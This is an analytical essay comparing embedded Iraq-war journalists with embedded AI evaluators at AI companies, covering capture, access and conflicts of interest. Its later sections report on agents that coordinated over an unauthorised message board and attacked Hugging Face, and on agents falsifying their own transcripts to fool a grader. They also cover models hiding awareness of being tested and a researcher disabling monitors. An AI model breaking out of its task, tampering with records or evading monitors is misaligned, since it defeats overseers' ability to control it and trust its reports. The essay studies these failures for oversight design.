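Most embeds with ground forces also saw the war from within an army that was winning quickly. An article about a successful advance will usually be more favorable to the military than one about a hospital ward, even if the same person writes both. The 2006 study is especially open to this problem because Haigh and colleagues searched for articles with the phrase "war in Iraq" in the headline or first paragraph, so their non-embedded group could include people writing from Washington. Lindner, by contrast,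 compared only reporters who were in Iraq.

Editors then decided what the public saw. On 24 March, ABC's evening news ran a report by its Pentagon correspondent that used pictures from several embeds and two ten-second clips, followed by short taped pieces from two more embeds. An early evening programme on CNN that day ran six separate embedded reports, averaging more than 100 seconds each. A coder who rates the tone of such a programme is rating the producers' choices as well as the reporters'.

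A better comparison would follow the same reporters over time. Most embeds left their units after Baghdad fell, so a researcher could compare what each wrote before and after leaving. This would hold the reporter and usually the newspaper constant. But the war changed at the same time, so the most useful reporters to follow would be those who left a unit and later joined another.

### What could happen in an office

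Most of the conditions that Pfau thought would speed up bonding are absent from an AI company. Assessors at OpenAI don't depend on their hosts for physical safety, and they can go home in the evening. If shared danger caused most of the bonding in Iraq, assessors should bond with their hosts more slowly. But Apollo Research's team will spend four months at OpenAI, much longer than the invasion lasted.

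Dependence on the host's sources carries over to AI companies more easily because it requires no friendship. An embedded evaluator uses the company's logs and talks to its staff, much as embedded journalists talked to soldiers. A report on the Hugging Face attack written from inside OpenAI would probably cover the failed monitors in more detail than the people at Hugging Face who had to deal with the damage. The report could be fair and accurate in every sentence and still leave out much of the harm.

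Evidence from other kinds of inspection suggests that familiarity matters. The New York Fed employee who noticed "capture" within three weeks was describing an ordinary office, where there was no danger. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 factory inspections for *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) and found that auditors reported fewer violations if they had inspected the same factory before. Improvements between visits probably don't explain this, because a new auditor should notice them too. The result is a good argument for rotating evaluators, although factory inspections usually last days, so auditors may have less time to form friendships than evaluators who work inside a company.

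An evaluator's professional ties to the host can be closer than anything an embed had. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Many evaluators and safety researchers read the same papers, go to the same conferences and may have been colleagues. An evaluator could find it awkward to write that a friend's monitoring system doesn't work.

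These ties don't always favour the company, though. An embed could admire the Marines and, like Roberts, report that they were furious with the army. An evaluator close to a safety team may be more willing to report that executives ignored it. After OpenAI fired Balesni, some of Balesni's former colleagues at Apollo may have felt less friendly towards OpenAI's management. Any study of closeness should therefore record whom the evaluator knows, not just how many people.

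An observer's hope of a job at the host company could also affect the report, since AI companies can usually pay more than a non-profit evaluator. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, looked at credit analysts who later went to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those from other agencies, but did not do so for the other companies they covered.

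Ed deHaan and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), a study of lawyers at the US financial regulator. Lawyers who later joined private firms had generally been tougher in enforcing the rules, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill. But those who joined firms that defended the regulator's targets showed some sign of leniency. An evaluator might likewise impress an AI company by finding a serious flaw, particularly if the company's own safety team is hiring, but a finding that embarrasses the chief executive is less likely to lead to a job offer.

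### How to measure it among evaluators

Simply comparing embedded and outside evaluators' reports would not measure the effect of closeness, because embedded evaluators also see more and the company reviews what they write. If their reports were milder, the reason might be friendship, reassuring evidence that outsiders hadn't seen, or cuts by the company. A useful experiment would have to separate these causes.

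The organisers could assemble a file of transcripts, logs, monitoring records and test results from one completed training run. They would then randomly divide qualified evaluators into two groups. One group would work on the file in the company's offices for six weeks, eating lunch with the staff. The other would get the same file elsewhere and never meet the staff. Both groups could send written questions, and everyone would see the answers. Every evaluator would deposit a draft with an outside custodian before the company read it, so that later cuts could not affect the comparison.

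This would let researchers measure the same things that people have argued about since 2003:

- **Tone:** Raters would judge each draft without knowing who wrote it or where. This would avoid the problem with the Defense Department coders, who could identify the embeds' articles.
- **Subjects and sources:** Researchers would count how many findings rested on staff members' accounts, and how many concerned managers' decisions or harm to people outside the company.
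- **Accuracy:** The organisers would plant known faults in a copy of the records, such as a monitor that was off for nine days. They would count how many each evaluator found, how serious the evaluator thought they were, and how many false alarms there were.

The accuracy test would be easier to run at an AI company than on a battlefield, where nobody could plant a known event and check who reported it correctly. It would still cover only the kinds of fault the organisers had thought of.

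Assigning inspectors to companies at random is practical. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes how Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did it with pollution auditors, in an experiment involving 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show what random assignment would achieve alone.

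The harder problem is sample size. The gap in tone that Haigh and colleagues found was about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Researchers would need about 60 independent reports from each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap that size, but OpenAI's November programme has only four assessor organisations.

A cheaper test would be to have evaluators grade the seriousness of the same documented incidents at several companies, once before working inside one of them and again afterwards. Suppose evaluators returning from OpenAI graded OpenAI's incidents as a point less serious than before but left Anthropic's grades unchanged, while those returning from Anthropic did the opposite. Neither strict grading nor a difference in how bad the two companies' incidents were could explain the result. The grades from before the placement would also show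 whether a company had picked people who already liked it.

The graders would need a full account of each incident, because someone who has worked at OpenAI might rate a fault as less serious for a good reason, such as knowing that the repair worked. Apollo Research's six people could each do the grading in an afternoon. Six is too few to settle the question, but if every later placement used the same incidents, the results could be combined.

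## Who can end the access, and what that does to the observer

An evaluator can go easy on a company without feeling any warmth towards it. OpenAI approves the people who come in and decides how much they see and whether to invite them back. An evaluator who hopes to return can guess which findings would annoy the people making those decisions, and may tone them down before anyone asks. This can happen even if OpenAI threatens no one and doesn't want a softer report.

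Suppose a frank report would win an evaluator some credit with the public but raise the chance of losing the next placement by 20 percentage points. The evaluator gains by softening the report if a fifth of the placement's value exceeds the value of that credit. The placement is worth a lot when there are only about five companies to study, because an evaluator whom one company rejects has few alternatives.

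A reporter who softened stories to keep a placement has no reason to do so once it is over, but one who is fond of a platoon will probably still be fond of it after going home. Sympathy also leads observers to protect people they know, while fear of losing access leads them to protect whoever grants it, perhaps an executive they have never met. Researchers could try to separate the two effects by comparing evaluators on their last visit to a company with evaluators who hope to come back.

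A host can also get milder reports from honest observers by choosing whom to invite back. If ten evaluators write what they think and the company invites back only the five least critical, the next year's reports will be milder.

### Expulsions during the invasion

In 2003 a commander who wanted to remove an embed for cause had to notify the public affairs office at Central Command first. If nobody lower down could settle a dispute, the Pentagon's public affairs office decided it, and the guidance required everyone involved to move fast enough to preserve the story's news value. On paper, then, an angry commander couldn't simply expel a reporter. Because places belonged to news organisations, a large newspaper that lost one embed still had others, though a small one might lose its only embed.

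The best-known removals were over disclosing troop positions. Geraldo Rivera left after drawing a map in the sand. Around the same time, Marines escorted Philip Smucker, a freelancer for the *Christian Science Monitor*, away from the front. Smucker was travelling with a Marine unit but was not an official embed. The Pentagon said he had given away the unit's location in a broadcast interview. His editor replied that other news reports had already included much the same information.

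The hope of having their access renewed can't have influenced embeds much during the invasion. The fighting lasted weeks, the Pentagon tied each reporter to one unit, and few can have been planning a second placement while they wrote about the first. Studies of embeds' tone in 2003 therefore provide little evidence about this motive. It would have grown during the occupation, when reporters went back to Iraq and Afghanistan year after year and needed the military's consent each time.

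### Getting back in

In those later years, the military's reasons for shutting journalists out had less to do with troop positions. In December 2005, the US command in Kuwait withdrew the credentials of two journalists from the *Virginian-Pilot*, a newspaper in Norfolk, Virginia, saying they had broken a ban on photographing damaged vehicles. In 2008, the photographer Zoriah Miller published pictures of Marines killed by a suicide bomber in Anbar province. The Marines ended his embed and tried to bar him from other military facilities. They argued that the enemy could learn from the pictures how well the attack had worked. The ground rules did protect that kind of information, but under the Marines' interpretation they would cover almost any photograph of a successful attack.

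In 2009 the army refused to let Heath Druzin embed with a brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division in Mosul. Druzin reported for *Stars and Stripes*, a newspaper that the Pentagon partly funds but whose editorial independence Congress protects. A public affairs officer wrote that Druzin had had the chance to see Iraqi forces working well with the Americans and had "refused to highlight" it. The army also objected to an article in which he reported that many people in Mosul wanted the Americans to leave. The newspaper appealed and lost. The army did offer Druzin a place with a different unit, but any reporter in Iraq could now see that a unit might hold it against them if they left out good news.

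That August, *Stars and Stripes* revealed that the military in Afghanistan was paying the Rendon Group, a Washington public relations firm, to profile reporters who applied to embed. The firm rated their past work as positive, neutral or negative. Military officials denied using the ratings to decide who could embed, but an army officer then acknowledged that officials had turned reporters away based on the profiles as recently as 2008. The military cancelled the contract within days.

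The following summer Michael Hastings published an article in *Rolling Stone* in which aides to General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, mocked senior members of the Obama administration. McChrystal lost his job. Hastings had arranged to embed with another unit, and the military withdrew its approval. A Pentagon spokesman said that nobody had a right to embed and that the arrangement depended on trust. A federal appeals court had already ruled in 2004, in a suit brought by the publisher Larry Flynt, that the Constitution gave *Hustler* reporters no right to accompany American troops into combat.

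These cases show that the military sometimes used access to reward or punish coverage. We can't tell from them how other reporters reacted, because a reporter who dropped a paragraph to stay on good terms with a brigade would have left no record of it.

### The Pentagon's press badges

In October 2025 the Pentagon tried to attach conditions to a much more ordinary kind of access, the badges that let reporters walk around its headquarters. An early version of the policy, from September, said that even unclassified information needed officials' approval before release. After protests, the department revised the policy to require reporters to acknowledge that it could treat them as a security risk, and take away their badges, if they solicited information that staff had no authority to disclose. Seeking such information is a large part of a defence correspondent's job.

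Nearly every major outlet refused to sign, including the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, Reuters, CNN and Fox News. One America News, a small pro-Trump channel, signed. On 15 October dozens of reporters handed in their badges and left. The department soon announced a new press corps, largely from outlets friendly to the administration, and so replaced its critics without having to expel any of them.

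The outlets could refuse and keep reporting because they had other ways of getting stories. In November the *Washington Post* reported that American forces had carried out a second strike that killed survivors of an attack on a suspected drug boat. Its reporters learned this from sources, so they didn't need a desk in the building.

The *New York Times* sued in December 2025. In March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment, and also the Fifth, because it was too vague for reporters to know what would get their badges revoked. He ordered the department to restore the *Times* reporters' credentials. The department said it would appeal and issued new rules that closed the reporters' workspace and required escorts inside the building. In April Friedman found that these rules didn't comply with his order.

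Under American law, the government may not have to let reporters in, but once it opens a place to the press it can't choose among them by viewpoint. In a 1977 case about White House passes, an appeals court held that when the government refuses a reporter a pass, it must give notice, a chance to reply and a written reason. These rules don't bind private companies, so if OpenAI removed an evaluator over an unwelcome report, the evaluator would have little to rely on except the contract.

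### Staying on the company's good side

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access to private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Chan thought this also led to short testing windows and limited API access. An evaluator who could lose access by offending a company can't push very hard for another week of testing.

OpenAI is in control at every stage of the November pilots. It can reject a member of Transluce's staff over security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest. These are sensible grounds, though a company could stretch "confidentiality" to exclude someone with a record of publishing things it dislikes. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access during the work. Transluce's six weeks end around mid-January, and the two organisations plan to start a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.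 Transluce may well be writing its first report while it negotiates its second visit.

OpenAI told NPR it expects to start small and deepen the relationship later, which is a reasonable way to test an arrangement that hardly anyone has tried. But an evaluator who has received a little access and a promise of more has a stronger reason to please the company than one who received full access at the start.

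Alex Meinke of Apollo Research complained publicly that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to part of one model's training. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Faisal reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had mischaracterised the initial access the company meant to give. Chen said the company was disappointed that Meinke had tried to sway its decisions before the talks were over.

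Chen may be right about the scope. If the two sides were still negotiating, Meinke could have mistaken an opening offer for a final one. Nightingale, which had exposed the agents' messages on the German wiki, sided with Apollo and wrote in a memo that the access was too limited to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. Whoever is right, the rebuke came from a senior executive at the company that decides what Apollo will see next, and every other evaluator could read it. OpenAI's safety staff had already seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute partly about talking to outsiders.

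There is also evidence that OpenAI tolerates bad news. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June was unflattering, but OpenAI chose METR again in November. OpenAI also invited Apollo Research into the pilot after the two had worked together on several studies, even though one had shown that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

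OpenAI needs the evaluators too. Faisal reports that it has resisted government-led oversight partly by arguing that outside organisations can do the checking. That argument would be hard to sustain if OpenAI expelled one of them, and it has few others to invite. Evaluators therefore have some bargaining power, though probably less in a private disagreement over one paragraph of a report than in a public dispute over the whole assignment.

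### Payment, jobs and Goodfire

Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies devices and a workspace. METR similarly states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units in which companies measure model use).

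An evaluator that refuses fees avoids the crudest conflict of interest but still depends on the company for access. METR labels its past evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 as partnerships, and those of DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models, as having had no company involvement. Anyone can download the Chinese models' weights, so METR could test them even if their makers disliked the results, but an evaluator can see OpenAI's internal monitoring logs only if OpenAI provides access.

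Individual evaluators may also want jobs at the companies they evaluate. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before someone can move between an organisation and the body that checks it. Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it has large gaps. The AEF-1 checklist covers evaluators who work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but has no question about those who recently left the company or are considering an offer from it.

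Bak-Coleman notes that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, although the checklist correctly stated that nobody was working for both. Bak-Coleman also notes that a contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, and this was not recorded on that report's checklist. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

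Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks comes from METR's own published disclosures, so METR was not hiding them. These examples also don't show that anyone skewed a finding. But a pending job offer seems more serious than a past job. A former employee may have grudges as well as loyalties, while someone waiting for an offer has an obvious reason to be agreeable. Barring everyone who had worked at a company in the past four years would disqualify many of the people who understand its systems best. Disclosure is probably enough for old jobs, but anyone negotiating for a new one at the company should leave the evaluation.

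Goodfire has the most complicated position of the four assessors. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, so OpenAI has let in a company in which its closest rival may still hold a stake. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but would let it continue the work. Mowshowitz relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Declining that much money is some evidence of independence, but a business that works for AI companies, and that one of them has considered buying, has more to lose from an angry client than a non-profit does. This matters less than it would if the public were relying on Goodfire's findings, which are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

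Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that turns down OpenAI's money must raise funds elsewhere, and a donor who owns OpenAI shares may also dislike an alarming report about the company.

### The evaluators' conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 contains five minimum conditions. Transluce has published enough about its pilot for readers to compare it with those conditions.

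| What the signatories want | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Independence: no ownership or control by a frontier company, no other significant business with one, no reward that depends on findings; full editorial control | No payment; editorial control, apart from limits on publication |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to say where they disagree | One of four organisations, each with its own subject |
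| Transparency: narrow non-disclosure agreements, direct contact with the board, redactions only for a limited time and for listed reasons | Direct contact with the safety committee of the foundation's board; OpenAI can ask to redact any non-public information |
| No retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits; funding that continues regardless | No such protection listed |
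| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected tests |

Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that fell well short of what the letter asked for. The choice was defensible because the public will learn more from six weeks with a few internal tests than from no visit, and Transluce was open about the shortfall. It also shows that evaluators can insist on very little while companies are free to refuse.

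The condition on retaliation comes closest to addressing the problem of renewal, but a company could punish an evaluator by inviting someone else next time, without suing or cutting off funding. To prevent that, someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluators.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that this would help comes from the Gujarat pollution experiment by Duflo and colleagues. Many polluting plants there had to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and decided whether to rehire it.

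The reports were close to useless. Under this system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when 59 per cent actually did. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit.

The researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for two years at about half of the 473 plants in the experiment. They assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate.

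Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firms audited more accurately under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its normal rules.

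The experiment changed several things at once, and it measured pollution, which is fairly easy to check. A second team can re-measure a chimney's emissions more easily than it can re-test whether a model is deceiving its developer. The auditors' incentives also differ. Gujarat's auditors competed on price to write reports that the public hardly saw, whereas METR and Apollo publish under their own names and would lose a great deal if they were caught slanting a result.

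### What AI companies could copy

Central payment would be the easiest change to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on computing, and the fund would pay evaluators' salaries for a fixed period whatever they found. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December, a deadline that Hashim and colleagues also report, and the fund would suit those auditors. Without it, each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, which is how Gujarat's system worked before the experiment.

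Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. Apollo specialises in scheming and Goodfire in models' internal workings, so a lottery among the four assessors could send people with the wrong expertise. Conflicts of interest would rule out others. Even if all four could do the same job, an evaluator would have a one in four chance of drawing the same company again the next year, though this does no harm if the company's opinion of the last report doesn't affect the draw. An independent body could get most of the benefit by choosing evaluators without a lottery. Companies could still object in writing to an individual on security grounds, and the body could publish how often each company did so.

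Rechecking would work for some findings. A second team could search a random sample of the same transcripts, or rerun a test on the same checkpoint, and compare its results with the first team's. The company would have to preserve the material and let more people see it, and there may not be many qualified people left to ask. Bonuses for accuracy look less promising, because nobody knows the right answer to most questions about a model's intentions, but they could work for faults that the organisers had planted. The fund would have to pay the bonuses and base them on accuracy, so that correctly finding nothing wrong could earn as much as finding a disaster.

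None of these changes would give an observer access. A fund can keep paying an evaluator whom OpenAI has removed, but it can't restore the evaluator's access to the logs. Gujarat's plants couldn't shut auditors out, because the state required audits. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes audit access to AI companies as becoming a legal obligation too. Until then, a contract could partly protect access by fixing the length of the placement in advance, allowing removal only for a stated breach, and letting someone outside the company decide whether the breach had happened.

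## How much one observer can see

Even an observer whose access is secure can look at only a few things at a time. In 2003 critics said that embeds had a "soda straw" view, because each saw one unit closely and almost nothing of the rest of the war. Wright records that Donald Rumsfeld made the same point the day after the invasion began, when he said television was showing "slices of the war in Iraq".

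Walton reports that 90 per cent of the journalists in Fahmy and Johnson's survey said that embeds gave only a narrow slice of the conflict. George Wilson of the *National Journal* compared an embed to the second dog in a dogsled team, which sees a lot of the dog in front and a little to either side.

### How newsrooms combined the slices

Most embeds with ground forces lived with a brigade, a battalion or a company. Wright counted only 31 out of 542 at the headquarters of a division or above, where a reporter could follow an operation from plan to result. All but one of those 31 worked for large national organisations. A division had more than 250 infantry squads, and one public affairs officer warned that a firefight involving a single squad would always get live coverage, even if a senior commander thought it unimportant.

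Editors were supposed to supply what a single embed could not see. A large organisation had several embeds, more unilaterals, and correspondents at the Pentagon, at the White House and in foreign capitals, and its editors combined their reports. One bureau chief told Wright that the overall view was the main story and the embeds' reports were sidebars. A small newspaper with one or two embeds relied on news agencies for everything else. Embeds also heard the wider news from their editors or the BBC and passed it on to commanders.

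This worked only if somebody had seen the missing part, and headquarters often hadn't. Central Command learned from the pictures that American units were driving into the centre of Baghdad, at the same time as the media did. A reporter at headquarters who asked what an embed's footage meant might be asking an officer who had just seen it for the first time.

Adding more embeds didn't broaden the coverage if they were all on the same side. On 25 March, British officers and reporters travelling with British forces outside Basra described a civilian uprising in the city. Al Jazeera's correspondent inside Basra reported that the streets were calm. Few unilaterals could get that far forward because the roads were too dangerous. Embeds told Wright that they rarely had time to interview Iraqis, often had no translator, and met people who were reluctant to talk to anyone travelling with the Americans.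 An editor who combined 20 embeds' reports therefore still had only the American side's view. This fits Lindner's finding that embeds relied heavily on soldiers as sources.

### The records of an agent team

An evaluator who reads one AI agent's transcript sees even less. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack, launching tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR found that about 1,200 of them used one unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of agents on the board at "thousands", but METR's count is better because METR worked from the records.

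The agent that started the board misunderstood its own role. When others began posting, it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, and anyone who read only its transcript could have concluded the same. The investigators mistook "PHASEONE", a term in the messages, for a stage of some project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

Charnock and colleagues list dozens of records and systems that an evaluator could examine. For an agent team, the most useful records are these:

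| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Who asked for help, who assigned work, how a plan spread | Exchanges through other channels |
| Tool calls (the commands an agent runs, and their results) | What an agent did, and in what order | Actions in a lost or falsified part of the log |
| Permissions | What an agent was allowed to reach, and who approved it | Whether it used that access, or gained more by breaking in |
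| Reasoning text | Why an agent acted, and whether it recognised that it was breaking a rule | Reasons the model did not write down |
| Monitor alerts | What the company's software flagged, and when | Activity that no monitor covered |
| Human interventions | Who stopped, approved or ignored something, and how quickly | Decisions that people made in conversation |

An evaluator learns most by combining tool calls, reasoning text and messages. Tool calls could show that an agent had entered Hugging Face's systems, and its reasoning text could show that it knew this was outside its task. Only the messages showed how the work was organised. Of 30 agents the METR team picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

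Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all those that had done the most to coordinate the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. They had no log of human interventions, which might have shown whether anyone at OpenAI had done it, and why.

### The odds of finding a bad transcript

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents and each produces two transcripts a day. One evaluator reads 20 of the day's 2,000 transcripts, chosen at random, and spends 24 minutes on each. Any particular transcript has a 99 per cent chance of going unread.

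If k of the day's transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, the chance that the evaluator reads none of them is about 0.99^k, so the chance of reading at least one is about 1 − 0.99^k.

| Bad transcripts among 2,000 (k) | Chance that 20 random ones include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 64% |

Evaluators would have to read about 900 transcripts a day to have a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one of five bad ones. That would take 45 people reading 20 each. Even 20 a day is optimistic, because many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

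Sampling works much better for common behaviour. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts, about 700 of them from agents that joined the attack. Five chosen at random would have included at least one attacker 98 per cent of the time. But those transcripts were selected from agents that had used the message board. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in all (it has not published the exact number), five random transcripts from the whole set would have included an attacker only about 11 per cent of the time.

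The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered warning a human. They found between three and six cases, but none of those agents did so. If each case was in a different transcript, a random sample of 30 transcripts would have had only a 7 to 13 per cent chance of including one. An evaluator relying on that sample would probably have reported that no agent had considered warning anyone.

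### Automated search

Evaluators can have an AI model read every transcript and flag those that look suspicious. Suppose five of the 2,000 transcripts are bad, and the evaluator reads 20 of the flagged ones at random.

| Method | Share of bad transcripts flagged | Share of harmless ones flagged by mistake | Chance of reading at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reading | None | None | 5% |
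| Search | 80% | 2% | 90% |
| Weaker search | 52% | 2% | 75% |
| Search with more false alarms | 80% | 10% | 34% |

The rates of 80 and 52 per cent are METR's averages for monitors that could and could not read a model's reasoning, and the false-alarm rates are invented. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the search flags about 44 transcripts, and the evaluator can read nearly half of them. At 10 per cent, it flags about 200, and most of the bad ones go unread. Reducing false alarms can therefore help more than catching a larger share of the bad transcripts. The evaluator still has to recognise the problem when reading a bad transcript.

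These figures assume that the search misses each bad transcript independently. If it can't detect a certain kind of misbehaviour, it may miss all five, however well it scores on average. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where an early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. On its third visit, METR's team searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 cases, affecting about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All of the cases were small tests, and they were obvious once somebody looked for them.

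Results also depend on which model does the searching. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which detection depended on how strong the reviewing model was relative to the agent. An evaluator who must use an older model to check a newer one may therefore miss more.

In the Hugging Face investigation, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three investigators could only partly check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

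The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Pfau had expected embedded journalists to pick up their units' values in a similar way, but an editor could usually read an embed's whole story. METR saw no sign that the model was misleading its users on purpose, though it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

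### Replaying what happened

An evaluator with the right access can reread exactly what an AI agent saw and wrote, then run the model again in the same situation with one detail changed. If the model attacks only when its task is impossible, for instance, the evaluator has evidence about what causes the attacks. The journalists embedded in Iraq could not rerun a battle to see whether the same platoon would fire again.

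METR wants independent investigators to be able to do this with every model involved in an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would also search the training data to see how often similar behaviour occurs there. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of that data and observe the effect on the model.

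None of this was possible with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted afterwards. The company told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Cutting off access to a model that had just broken into another company was sensible, but a controlled way to run it again would have been useful. Even then, a faithful replay would have needed hundreds of interacting agents and a safe copy of the systems they attacked.

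The transcripts available for rereading were also incomplete. The investigators estimate that these covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset, and some transcripts seem to end early.

### Models that recognise a test

Soldiers could see the reporter, and some no doubt behaved better in front of a camera. An AI model can also suspect that it is being tested, but it may not write this down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model. The model mentioned being tested 0.8 per cent of the time, but its internal workings showed signs of awareness 6.5 per cent of the time. An observer who read all of its reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

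A model's suspicion that it is being tested can have a large effect on its behaviour, as Hobbhahn's results suggested. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed the o3 model's thoughts about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The figures come from one model in artificial situations, so an evaluator can't use them to correct another model's results.

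Writers who expect their records to be read can distort them, even if no one reads them. During the Hugging Face incident, agents reasoned that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating, and this led them to experiment with falsifying entries. According to METR, OpenAI used no such check. The agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, so they mostly had an automated grader in mind.

A clean record is hard to interpret. In June METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to distinguish better behavior from hidden misbehavior with the usual tests before release, and says evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

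### Who selects the material

A commander could keep an embedded journalist away from a raid, but a journalist who went along saw it directly. An evaluator at an AI company sees only what a search returns, and the company may have run the search. OpenAI first gave METR's team about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI staff had chosen them by looking for known signs of the break-in.

The team tested this selection by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them, most of which were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the set contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. This time the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted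 them, and another six to an agent in the new set.

OpenAI's first selection was a reasonable way to start investigating a break-in, and nothing suggests that the company was hiding the rest. But people who search for known signs mostly find what they already know about. The investigators learned that agents had successfully falsified records only after they received the larger set. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they would have written their report from less than a third of the evidence.

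They also relied on OpenAI's model to read the transcripts, and copies of that model made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident. An evaluator could repeat the search with a model from another developer. OpenAI would not want to send its logs to a competitor, but it could run a model with public weights on its own machines. The evaluator could also plant known cases among the transcripts and count how many each model found.

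### Live presence and complete logs

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, best shows what evaluators have been able to inspect across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. They gave METR access to their internal models, shared details of the models' design and privately reported some incidents. METR added results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

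METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Much of this evidence came from the companies. Anthropic was the only one where a METR researcher worked inside to test the monitoring, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Current models have to reason in writing to do anything this hard, so METR judged that it would be very difficult for these models to beat the monitors. METR needed live access to find the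 weaknesses, and information about how the models work to judge how much those weaknesses mattered.

The exercise covered February and March, so it could not have examined the July experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. METR has since carried out a second exercise, covering August to October.

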